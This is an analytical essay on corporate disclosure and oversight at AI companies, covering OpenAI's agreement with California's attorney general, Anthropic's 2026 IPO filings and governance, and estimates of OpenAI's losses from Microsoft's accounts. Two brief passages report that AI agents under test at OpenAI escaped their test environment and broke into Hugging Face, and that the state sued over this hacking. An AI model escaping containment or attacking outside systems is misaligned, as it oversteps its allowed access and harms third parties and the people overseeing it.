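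The strength of the approval right depends largely on how the contract defines those terms. The memorandum's wording could fit a right to approve every new model, or a much weaker right to approve only the few models that the company itself has classified as dangerous. The reference to current practice doesn't help outsiders tell which, because OpenAI had not published a description of its practice either.

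A second contract, the Support and Services Agreement, requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other help it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This term is generous on paper, and it is relevant to the later complaints that the safety committee lacked staff.

Renny Hwang, who signed the memorandum for the charity, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company, which the charity supervises. Sharing lawyers in this way is common in corporate groups, but it helps explain why Not For Private Gain (2026) asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

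### Who receives which information

Only one paragraph of the memorandum creates a new stream of information for the public. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward its mission. The other information duties run to the attorney general's office:

- Under paragraph 18, senior people from the PBC must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".
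- Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that takes away its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts to review such a change, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

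A notice that omits any material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. The attorney general can also ask for more information. But this requirement gives the attorney general only a right to advance warning. To stop a proposed change, the attorney general would have to persuade OpenAI or a court, with three weeks to prepare. The review of the restructuring took more than a year. The list of changes that require notice is also short. It does not include safety incidents, contracts with a director's own company, or decisions by the safety committee to delay a model. Going public requires notice only if it would involve one of the listed changes.

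| Information | Who gets it |
| --- | --- |
| The memorandum, the PBC's charter and the annual mission report | Anyone |
| The contract behind the safety committee's approval right, with any material amendments | California's attorney general |
| Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | California's attorney general |
| The 21-day notices and the facts that support them | California's attorney general |
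| The regular meetings | California's attorney general |
| OpenAI's submissions during the 2024–2025 reviews | The attorneys general and their advisers |
| The Support and Services Agreement | The PBC and the Foundation (the memorandum does not require a copy for the attorney general) |
| The board consent of September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers | The Foundation's board (the memorandum quotes one phrase from it) |

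The attorneys general may well have seen the last two documents during their reviews. The public has not, and is unlikely to get them from the officials because investigation files are mostly exempt from public-records requests. Californians can therefore find out that the committee has an approval right, but they can't read its terms. In a CalMatters report on the restructuring, carried by LAist, experts and advocates warned that the business could still end up in control and that important questions about the safeguards against this remained unanswered.

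There is a reasonable case for disclosing information to attorneys general in confidence. A company will tell a regulator things that it would fight to keep from the public, and an official who has the full contract can enforce it better than members of the public who have only a summary. But this case depends on the official using the information, and voters have almost no way to find out whether Bonta or Jennings has done so.

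### What the agreement takes on trust

In promising not to object to the deal, California Attorney General Bonta is "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations from OpenAI, which OpenAI has asserted are accurate in all material respects (paragraph 28). OpenAI represented, among other things, that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

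The wording protects the state, though it may also look like an admission that nobody checked. Under paragraph 22, Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts and nothing material about the business changed in a way that required an update.

A coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations has tried to use this. Its letter of May 2026 asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition also asked for an investigation of OpenAI's purchases from Cerebras Systems, a chip company, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the Cerebras contract was worth $20 billion and was signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman,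 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras.

The coalition might have a point about material facts if OpenAI was already negotiating that contract in October 2025 and did not mention it, but not if Bonta's staff knew all about it. Outsiders can't tell which is true because OpenAI's submissions are confidential. If OpenAI were found to have misled the state, the remedy would be unclear. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no fines, and a judge would be reluctant to unwind a restructuring that investors have relied on for a year.

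In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC over hacking by OpenAI's AI agents, under unfair-competition and nuisance law rather than charity law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. These are only allegations, but the duty to give his office "timely information" had been in force for the whole previous year and was evidently not enough to get him what he wanted.

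### What outsiders could check after a year

Two campaign groups have published reviews of OpenAI's compliance. Both opposed the restructuring, so neither is neutral, but no neutral auditor has published a review. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed and rated each commitment.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's Class N stock; the OpenAI Charter is still online |
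| Presumed compliant | 8 | The Foundation's approval rights; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule for safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or to be determined | 3 | Board committees; a second nonprofit-only director; the annual report |

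The reviewers' most common rating was "presumed compliant", which means they had seen no sign of a breach but probably would not have seen one if it had happened. They could confirm only five commitments. Four are visible from OpenAI's address, website or corporate filings. The fifth is the safety committee's power to halt releases, and the evidence for it came from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit, not from anything the agreements required OpenAI to publish.

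Two of the three "potentially noncompliant" ratings are weaker than they look. The first concerns the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and asks whether the company was putting safety first. It may not have been, but the rule is about what directors take into account, and a company can have terrible security without any director having thought about profit. Board minutes might show whether directors considered it, but they are confidential.

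The rating on independent directors has a similar problem. Not For Private Gain points out that most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in its industry, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026 and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This is a fair criticism of the board, but these ties are harder to call a breach, because paragraph 15 lets the PBC's own board decide who counts as independent, and Altman is the only director who works for the company.

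The complaint about resources is stronger. The reviewers found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC, and the safety committee consists of part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and by September it still had no chief executive. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners in October, overstates the memorandum's terms when it says the Foundation must staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum requires the PBC to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on how much that is. If the committee has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the board has not asked for any.

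The campaigners also disagree about whether OpenAI has kept its mission. The report card faults OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement, while Not For Private Gain rates the commitment to keep the mission unchanged as fulfilled. Not For Private Gain's reading of the agreement is better, because the agreement preserves the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, regardless of what OpenAI writes on its tax return.

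### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

When Not For Private Gain published its review, Kolter was still the only director on the Foundation's board who was not also on the PBC's. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add another. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the company until 2021 and later advised the US government on AI. Choosing him went beyond what the memorandum required, since any outsider would have satisfied it. The report card nonetheless calls the appointment a last-minute move and the "bare minimum", and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack.

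The campaigners' point about overlapping boards is more persuasive than their remark about timing. The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the power to fire the PBC's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the other two, Kolter and Christiano, thought the PBC's directors were neglecting safety, they would need votes from some of those same directors to replace them. Apart from the two outside directors, the memorandum's remedy for this conflict is a yearly training course on fiduciary duties, taught by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

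OpenAI tends to answer questions about the Foundation by describing its grants. In an update on the Foundation, OpenAI wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas such as curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, and resilience to AI's risks. This would be a start on an earlier commitment of $25 billion. Not For Private Gain approves of the subjects and of several of the people hired, but notes that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets. OpenAI has disclosed less about oversight. It has said that the safety committee will oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but not whether the committee knew about the failures that led up to it.

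### The first annual mission report

OpenAI could answer such questions publicly in the annual report. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the first report would have been due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published one by early September. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since.

The one-sentence requirement goes further than Delaware's own reporting rule for PBCs, but it doesn't list topics, require an outside auditor, set a calendar date or specify a penalty. OpenAI could arguably comply with a promotional account of its products and the Foundation's grants. Since the report has to demonstrate "progress", it isn't clear that it must also cover setbacks.

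Not For Private Gain has proposed eight topics to fill the gap. Several are requests for the missing documents about the safety committee. The others would be more revealing than they may sound:

- how and when the committee learned of security incidents, and what it did about them
- whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon
- how directors handle conflicts between their duties to the two boards, with examples
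- which directors the PBC counts as independent, and by what standard
- what OpenAI has done to prepare for keeping its Charter promise to help a safety-conscious rival

OpenAI has no legal duty to cover any of these topics. The attorneys general could press it to do so at one of their quarterly meetings, and Not For Private Gain has encouraged them to pay close attention to what OpenAI discloses on these topics.

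### Companies that have no charity

Of the three companies Lévesque compared, only OpenAI has a charity in its structure. An attorney general has no general duty to supervise the mission of a public benefit corporation (PBC) like Anthropic, and only its larger stockholders can enforce that mission in court. The California memorandum refers to the state's duty to protect the assets of "public benefit corporations", but in California's charity law that phrase means a type of nonprofit, not a for-profit company like Anthropic.

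Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, as a purpose trust, which Delaware allows for aims that need not be charitable. The power to enforce the trust belongs to the company and to sufficiently large groups of long-standing stockholders. An attorney general might still argue that the trust is charitable in substance because its purpose is to benefit humanity. But the state would have much less to protect than it did with OpenAI's charity, which had taken in tax-deductible donations and wanted to exchange valuable rights it owned in a business. Anthropic's trust mainly holds a right to elect directors.

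Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation, including Anthropic and Google, for abuse of its powers. Revocation is an extreme punishment for misconduct and useless as a routine way to get information. If Anthropic's trustees agreed to give up their power to elect directors, they would not have to give any attorney general the 21 days' notice that the OpenAI Foundation must give California's.

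## Securities law and the moment a private company must open its books

Anthropic has no charity for an attorney general to supervise. It first published its accounts in October 2026, because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give buyers a prospectus, unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover nearly any sale to institutions and rich individuals, so a company can grow very large before it has to register an offering.

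### How private companies raise billions

The most widely used exemption is the SEC's Rule 506(b), which sets no limit on how much money a company can raise. The company may sell to any number of accredited investors, a category that covers most institutions with over $5 million in assets and individuals with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million (not counting their home). It may also sell to up to 35 other people, but must give them financial information. It can't advertise the shares. A related rule, 506(c), allows advertising if every buyer is accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to check.

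Investors who put in billions can refuse to pay until they have seen the accounts, so the law leaves them to protect themselves. They usually sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the accounts.

The public gets Form D, a short notice that the company must file within 15 days of the first sale. It lists the directors and executives, the exemption used, the amount raised so far and the number of investors. It doesn't include accounts or the investors' names. The form has a question about the size of the company's revenue, but the company may answer "Decline to Disclose". A company that fails to file does not automatically lose the exemption, and a company that relies on the statute itself instead of Rule 506 doesn't have to file at all.

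On May 28, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors, at a valuation of $965 billion. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) notes that AI companies paid for their expansion almost entirely with venture capital and private placements, which left the public with little idea of how much the companies depended on suppliers of cloud computing, chips and energy.

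### The limit on the number of stockholders

A company can also be required to report publicly because it has too many shareholders. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of shares and begin regular public reports once that class has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public.

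When Congress raised the limit in 2012, it also excluded people who received their shares as pay from the count. An AI company can therefore have thousands of employees with stock and count none of them. The other big gap is that the limit applies only to holders "of record", meaning the names on the company's own list. A fund with 10,000 investors counts as one holder, and so does a special-purpose vehicle, a shell company through which a group of people buy into a single startup. The SEC can count the investors behind a vehicle if the company knows that the vehicle's main purpose is to get around the limit, but that is hard to prove.

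A private company that sells more than $10 million of stock to its employees in a year must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. Employees receive this information as investors, and companies often require them to keep it confidential.

### From a confidential draft to the first trade

A company that decides to go public prepares an S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus. It can begin by submitting a confidential draft to the SEC. Congress created this option in 2012 for companies with modest revenue, and the SEC extended it to all companies by policy in 2017. Anthropic relied on the policy because its revenue is far too high for the statutory version.

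Anthropic announced its draft on June 1, 2026, four days after the private round. SEC rules restrict such a notice to basic facts, and Anthropic said only that it had submitted a draft, that it had the option to go public after the SEC's review, and that it had not set the number of shares or the price.

SEC staff then read the draft and send comments. They might ask the company to explain an accounting choice, back up a claim or describe a risk more fully, and the company replies with a new draft. The staff do not audit the accounts or decide whether the shares are a good investment. Their letters and the company's answers become public no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Readers can then see which disclosures Anthropic volunteered and which the staff requested.

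The company must publicly file the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. Anthropic filed on October 26 and announced the start of its roadshow on November 10, exactly 15 days later (Anthropic, 2026). The public had those 15 days to read a prospectus of more than 300 pages before the selling began. Large institutions may have had longer, because SEC rules allow a company to gauge their interest privately beforehand.

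| Date in 2026 | Step | What Anthropic made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1 | Confidential draft | A short notice |
| October 26 | Public S-1 | Accounts to June 30, share classes, 33 exhibits |
| November 2 | Amendment No. 1 | Third-quarter results, total purchase commitments |
| November 10 | Amendment No. 2, start of roadshow | 825 million shares at $70 to $78 |
| November 18 | SEC declares the registration effective | 980 million shares at $83 |
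| November 20 | Offering closes | 1,127 million shares sold, including the underwriters' option |

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, above its own range, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $93.5 billion. It was the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of SpaceX's, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

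When its public offering closed, Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting stock privately to seven business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) without registering those shares.

### What goes into a prospectus

A company of Anthropic's size must include:

- audited income and cash flow statements for three years and balance sheets for two, plus more recent unaudited figures
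- the main risks of the investment
- the shareholdings of directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock
- dealings of more than $120,000 between the company and its insiders
- the pay of its top executives
- its material contracts, as exhibits

The rule on insiders is much broader than the one in a charity's tax return. If OpenAI's operating company signed a contract with a firm in which Altman had a 10% stake, it would have to include the contract in a prospectus. But a company can leave out a contract if its insiders' only links to the other firm are seats on that firm's board and a combined stake of less than 10%. Several executives could hold valuable shares in a large supplier and still own less than 10% of it between them.

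The 5% rule covers only voting stock, so a company doesn't have to list an investor who owns a great deal of non-voting stock, although such an investor will often appear in the contracts.

Since 2019, companies have been able to black out parts of a material contract without asking the SEC first, if the information isn't material and the company treats it as private. SEC staff can later ask for an unredacted copy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed all 33 of Anthropic's exhibits and found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out.

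Even so, much in the agreements was new. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

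Anthropic withheld, among other terms, the price of each group of chips, some of the prices at which debt converts into shares, and the revenue targets in the Google agreement. A reader can learn that $30 billion depends on the targets but not whether Anthropic is close to meeting them. To withhold the targets, Anthropic had to conclude that they weren't material. That conclusion is defensible for a company with far more than $30 billion in the bank, but it is Anthropic's own judgment, and nobody outside the SEC can check it.

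### Anthropic's finances

Before the S-1, Anthropic disclosed its finances mainly through press releases that gave a revenue run rate, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. Most other public information about its finances came from other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them made by Anthropic.

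The S-1 included results for the first half of 2026. A week later, Anthropic added third-quarter results in Amendment No. 1, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | –$1.67 billion |
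| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | –$0.57 billion |

Revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

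Anthropic's S-1 reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but very little of that was money spent. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the accounting cost of honoring them rose with the value of its stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that investors had in effect already converted the notes. He calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

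His conclusion from this that Anthropic is profitable goes too far, because the company made an operating loss over the same six months and another in the following quarter. The cash balance also makes its finances look stronger than they are, since paying rent with Broadcom notes adds to its debt without reducing its cash. Most of the spending is still to come. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

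Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter by leaving it out of the first version. Mowshowitz didn't believe this, because 26 days is very little time to prepare accounts to the standard an S-1 requires, and he correctly predicted that the figures would appear in the next amendment. Anthropic also had little choice but to add them, because the latest balance sheet in a prospectus generally can't be more than about four and a half months old, and the June one would have been too old by November 18.

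In Amendment No. 1, Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models. Campaigners have had trouble getting OpenAI to answer questions about its internal safety decisions, but Anthropic published this assessment in a financial document, where leaving out a material risk can lead to a lawsuit. The company still chooses the wording, and Mowshowitz complains that the S-1 mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, treats aligning AI as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

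The prospectus still omits some information an investor might want, such as an overall valuation, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) observed from the second amendment. At $83 each, the 13.1 billion shares that Anthropic expected to have outstanding are worth about $1.09 trillion, or $1.32 trillion with the stock options and awards listed beside them. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the valuation at $1.5 trillion. The final offering was larger than the one in the amendment, but that explains only a small part of the difference, so the higher figure presumably includes more securities that could turn into shares.

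### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Outsiders had known since 2023 about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust's special Class T shares would let it choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, and would entitle it to advance notice of certain major decisions.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum user loops (2026), reconstructs the makeup of the company's board from the charter and news of appointments. By its account, the board had seven seats by October 7, 2026. The trust could elect four directors, the holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run the company, and investors with preferred stock had elected one director. One of the trust's seats was empty, so its directors were not yet a majority.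 There were three directors on each side, and if they split evenly, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break the tie.

Neither the trust agreement nor the stockholders' voting agreement was public at that point. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published nineteen days later, included the trust agreement as an attachment and set out a new set of share classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
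| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

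Class F was the biggest change. Its single share always has 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares exist, so selling more stock never takes away the founders' majority. If all the other votes add up to 1,000 million, Class F carries about 1,004 million (1,000 million × 0.501 ÷ 0.499). If Anthropic then issues another 1,000 million Class A shares, Class F rises to about 2,008 million.

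Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary (Class A) shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion in total. Even if all 13.1 billion of the company's shares could vote, the founders' Class A shares would bring their combined portion of the general vote to about 56%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so doesn't affect Class F.

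Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Outside stockholders in OpenAI are in a similar position because they have no say in appointing directors, although OpenAI's stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote.

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. So if only three were left, two of them could decide any general vote at the company.

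Class F does not cover the directors whom the trust elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust and the founders together choose the whole board, with the trust choosing the majority. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management and work through the directors they pick. Four of the five trustee seats are filled, by the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety, which fairly describes their backgrounds.

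Because one holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which would normally have only independent members. It also reports that after Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

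### How the trust can be overruled

Critics of the trust had asked since its early days whether investors could remove it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, used a copy of the charter ordered from Delaware. It found that stockholders needed a set threshold of votes to change the charter's terms on the trust, but the charter alone did not settle the author's worries.

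The charter in force in early October 2026 contained no provision for overriding the trust without the trust's consent. A user called loops inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Fortune (2026) had already reported in June on a paper that identified a power of termination held by a supermajority of Anthropic's investors.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the agreement among the founders with the S-1. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have a part in this through Class E stock, which has no financial value. Rijo notes that holders lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor.

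Early critics expected investors to remove a trust that put safety ahead of profit. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff, rather than investors, are best placed to overrule the trustees under the new structure. They own a great deal of Anthropic's stock, and the trust was supposed to consist of people who don't, though Anthropic's defenders would say that the founders and staff are the people most committed to its mission. Employees are a check on the founders only to the extent that they are willing to vote against their own bosses.

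### Liability for false statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets purchasers of registered shares sue over a material false statement or omission in the registration statement. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, though deliberate fraud is also a crime. The company has almost no defense if the statement was false and material, but its directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, so Anthropic's theoretical maximum is about $93.5 billion.

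If a company refuses to disclose something before an offering, the SEC can simply decline to declare its registration effective, and without that the company can't sell the securities.

The partners who bought $26.0 billion of unregistered stock cannot sue under Section 11. They would have to rely on their contracts or on the general rule against securities fraud, which requires proof of intent or recklessness. People who bought no shares cannot sue under Section 11 either, even if they relied on the prospectus's statements about safety. Courts tend to treat broad statements of good intentions, such as a claim that Anthropic is committed to responsible AI, as too vague to sue over. A false description of who elects its directors would be easier to challenge.

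Listing also made Anthropic subject to the $2 million threshold for public benefit corporations (PBCs). Shareholders who hold at least that much stock, about 24,100 shares at the offering price, can sue over how the directors balance profit and mission.

### The reports that follow

A listed company must file audited accounts once a year, unaudited ones after each of the other three quarters, and a notice within four business days of certain major events, such as the departure of a director. Its executives must report most trades in its stock within two business days. Anthropic's first annual report is due by March 31, 2027, and will be its first filing with audited figures for 2026.

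A public company may not always have to report quarterly. In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead, and Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the agency would propose giving them that choice. Supporters say quarterly reports are expensive and encourage short-term thinking. Atkins has also argued for requiring companies to disclose less and for giving newly listed ones more time before the full rules apply.

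Anthropic's figures illustrate what half-yearly reports would leave out. A report for January to June would have shown an operating loss of $693 million, but not that Anthropic lost $1.67 billion in the first quarter and then made nearly $1 billion in the second, or that it was losing money again by September.

### xAI's accounts inside SpaceX

Musk's xAI never filed its own prospectus. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and then went public, so SpaceX had to include xAI's results in its published accounts. *The LLM Public Offering* had expected Anthropic or OpenAI to be the first leading AI developer to open its business to this kind of inspection, but SpaceX, as xAI's owner, did so before either of them.

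Disclosure through a parent is less complete. US accounting rules require a company to report revenue and profit for each major segment of its business, but the segments depend on how management runs the company. xAI had bought the social network X in 2025, so a figure for the combined business can include advertising sales that have little to do with building AI models. A parent also has to file only the contracts that are material to the whole group, and a contract that would have been very important to xAI alone might not be material to SpaceX.

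### OpenAI's unseen prospectus

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026. In September, Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027 and is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. The date may change, since OpenAI can revise its plans without explaining why. In the meantime, anyone who invests can ask to see its accounts, but the public has only a leaked set for 2025.

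A public S-1 from OpenAI would probably settle several disputes about its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation is a large stockholder and appoints the directors, so OpenAI would have to describe its dealings with the Foundation and would very likely have to file the main contracts between them. These include the Support and Services Agreement and the contract that gives the Foundation's safety committee its approval right. OpenAI could redact some terms, but it would have difficulty arguing that the power to stop a model's release is immaterial to investors. The 2024 board consent that sets out the committee's powers is less certain to appear, because it is an internal resolution and not a contract.

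OpenAI would have to publish all this at least 15 days before its roadshow. If it withdraws before filing publicly, it never has to publish the draft.

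## What the filings of partners, investors and lenders reveal

OpenAI can keep its accounts private until it files a public prospectus, but parts of its finances appear in the reports that its publicly listed partners and investors must make to their own shareholders. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and rents computers to it, Oracle supplies it with data centers, and SoftBank has invested heavily in it.

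### Equity method and fair value

How a stake appears in an investor's accounts depends first on control. An investor that controls a company must consolidate it, which means adding all of its revenue, costs and debts to the investor's own. Microsoft does not consolidate OpenAI. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft concluded that it was not the "primary beneficiary" of any such investment, the party that both directs a company's most important activities and bears a large part of its gains or losses. (After OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) described Microsoft as "no longer the controlling investor", but Microsoft's accounts had not treated it as one before either.)

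An investor with significant influence over a company but no control generally accounts for its stake using the equity method. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI math is still a black box* puts the typical stake at 20% to 50%. The investor records what it paid, then adds its share of the company's profit or subtracts its share of the loss. It also reports that share in its own income. If it pays $10 billion for 30% of a company that then loses $2 billion, it books a loss of $0.6 billion and values the stake at $9.4 billion. The calculation doesn't use the price at which the company's shares trade.

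SoftBank accounts for its OpenAI shares at fair value, which means it estimates what they would sell for and books any change as a gain or loss. In the quarter to September 2025, it reported a gain of more than ¥2 trillion (roughly $14 billion) on OpenAI, while Microsoft reported a loss of $4.1 billion. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI was losing money while investors were paying more for its shares. Microsoft's figure is far more useful for working out OpenAI's results.

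Microsoft's balance sheet is of limited use for working out what its OpenAI stake is worth. In June 2026 it listed all of the company's equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at $12.0 billion. The newsletter Deep Quarry cites an estimate of $135 billion for the OpenAI stake alone at the time of OpenAI's restructuring.

### Estimating OpenAI's loss from Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.086 billion in the quarter to September 2025, the last before the restructuring. This is an after-tax figure, because Microsoft can set the loss against its other taxable profits. At a combined federal and state tax rate of about 25%, Microsoft's loss before tax was $3.086 billion ÷ 0.75, or $4.1 billion. Calcbench's *Microsoft and Its OpenAI Losses* (2025) found the same $4.1 billion in Microsoft's accounts, up from $688 million a year earlier.

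The next step is to divide by Microsoft's share of OpenAI. Deep Quarry gives this as 27%, or 32.5% without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The right figure for the quarter was probably somewhere between the two:

- $4.1 billion ÷ 0.325 = $12.6 billion
- $4.1 billion ÷ 0.27 = $15.2 billion

Press estimates were lower. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* repeated a figure from The Register that matches $3.1 billion divided by 27%. The $3.1 billion is net of Microsoft's tax saving, so that calculation understates OpenAI's loss. Heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* put the loss at up to $12.1 billion.

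All these estimates assume that the $4.1 billion was purely Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, and there is good evidence that it was. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*, when an analyst asked about it on Microsoft's earnings call, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that the whole increase came from OpenAI's losses and that the new agreement with OpenAI had not affected the number.

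The estimates also assume that both companies' figures cover the same three months. Microsoft's accounting policy lets it record such investments up to three months late, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it does so for OpenAI.

The shakiest assumption is that Microsoft's share of the losses equals its share of the company. In its 2026 annual report, Microsoft says it uses a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. It works out what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values on its books, and reports the change in that amount as its gain or loss. The amount depends on the order in which investors would be paid, which Microsoft has not published. If other investors absorb losses before Microsoft does, OpenAI's real loss was larger than dividing Microsoft's loss by its ownership share suggests.

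Even a correct figure would not measure the cash OpenAI used, because a net loss can include large accounting charges, as Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026.

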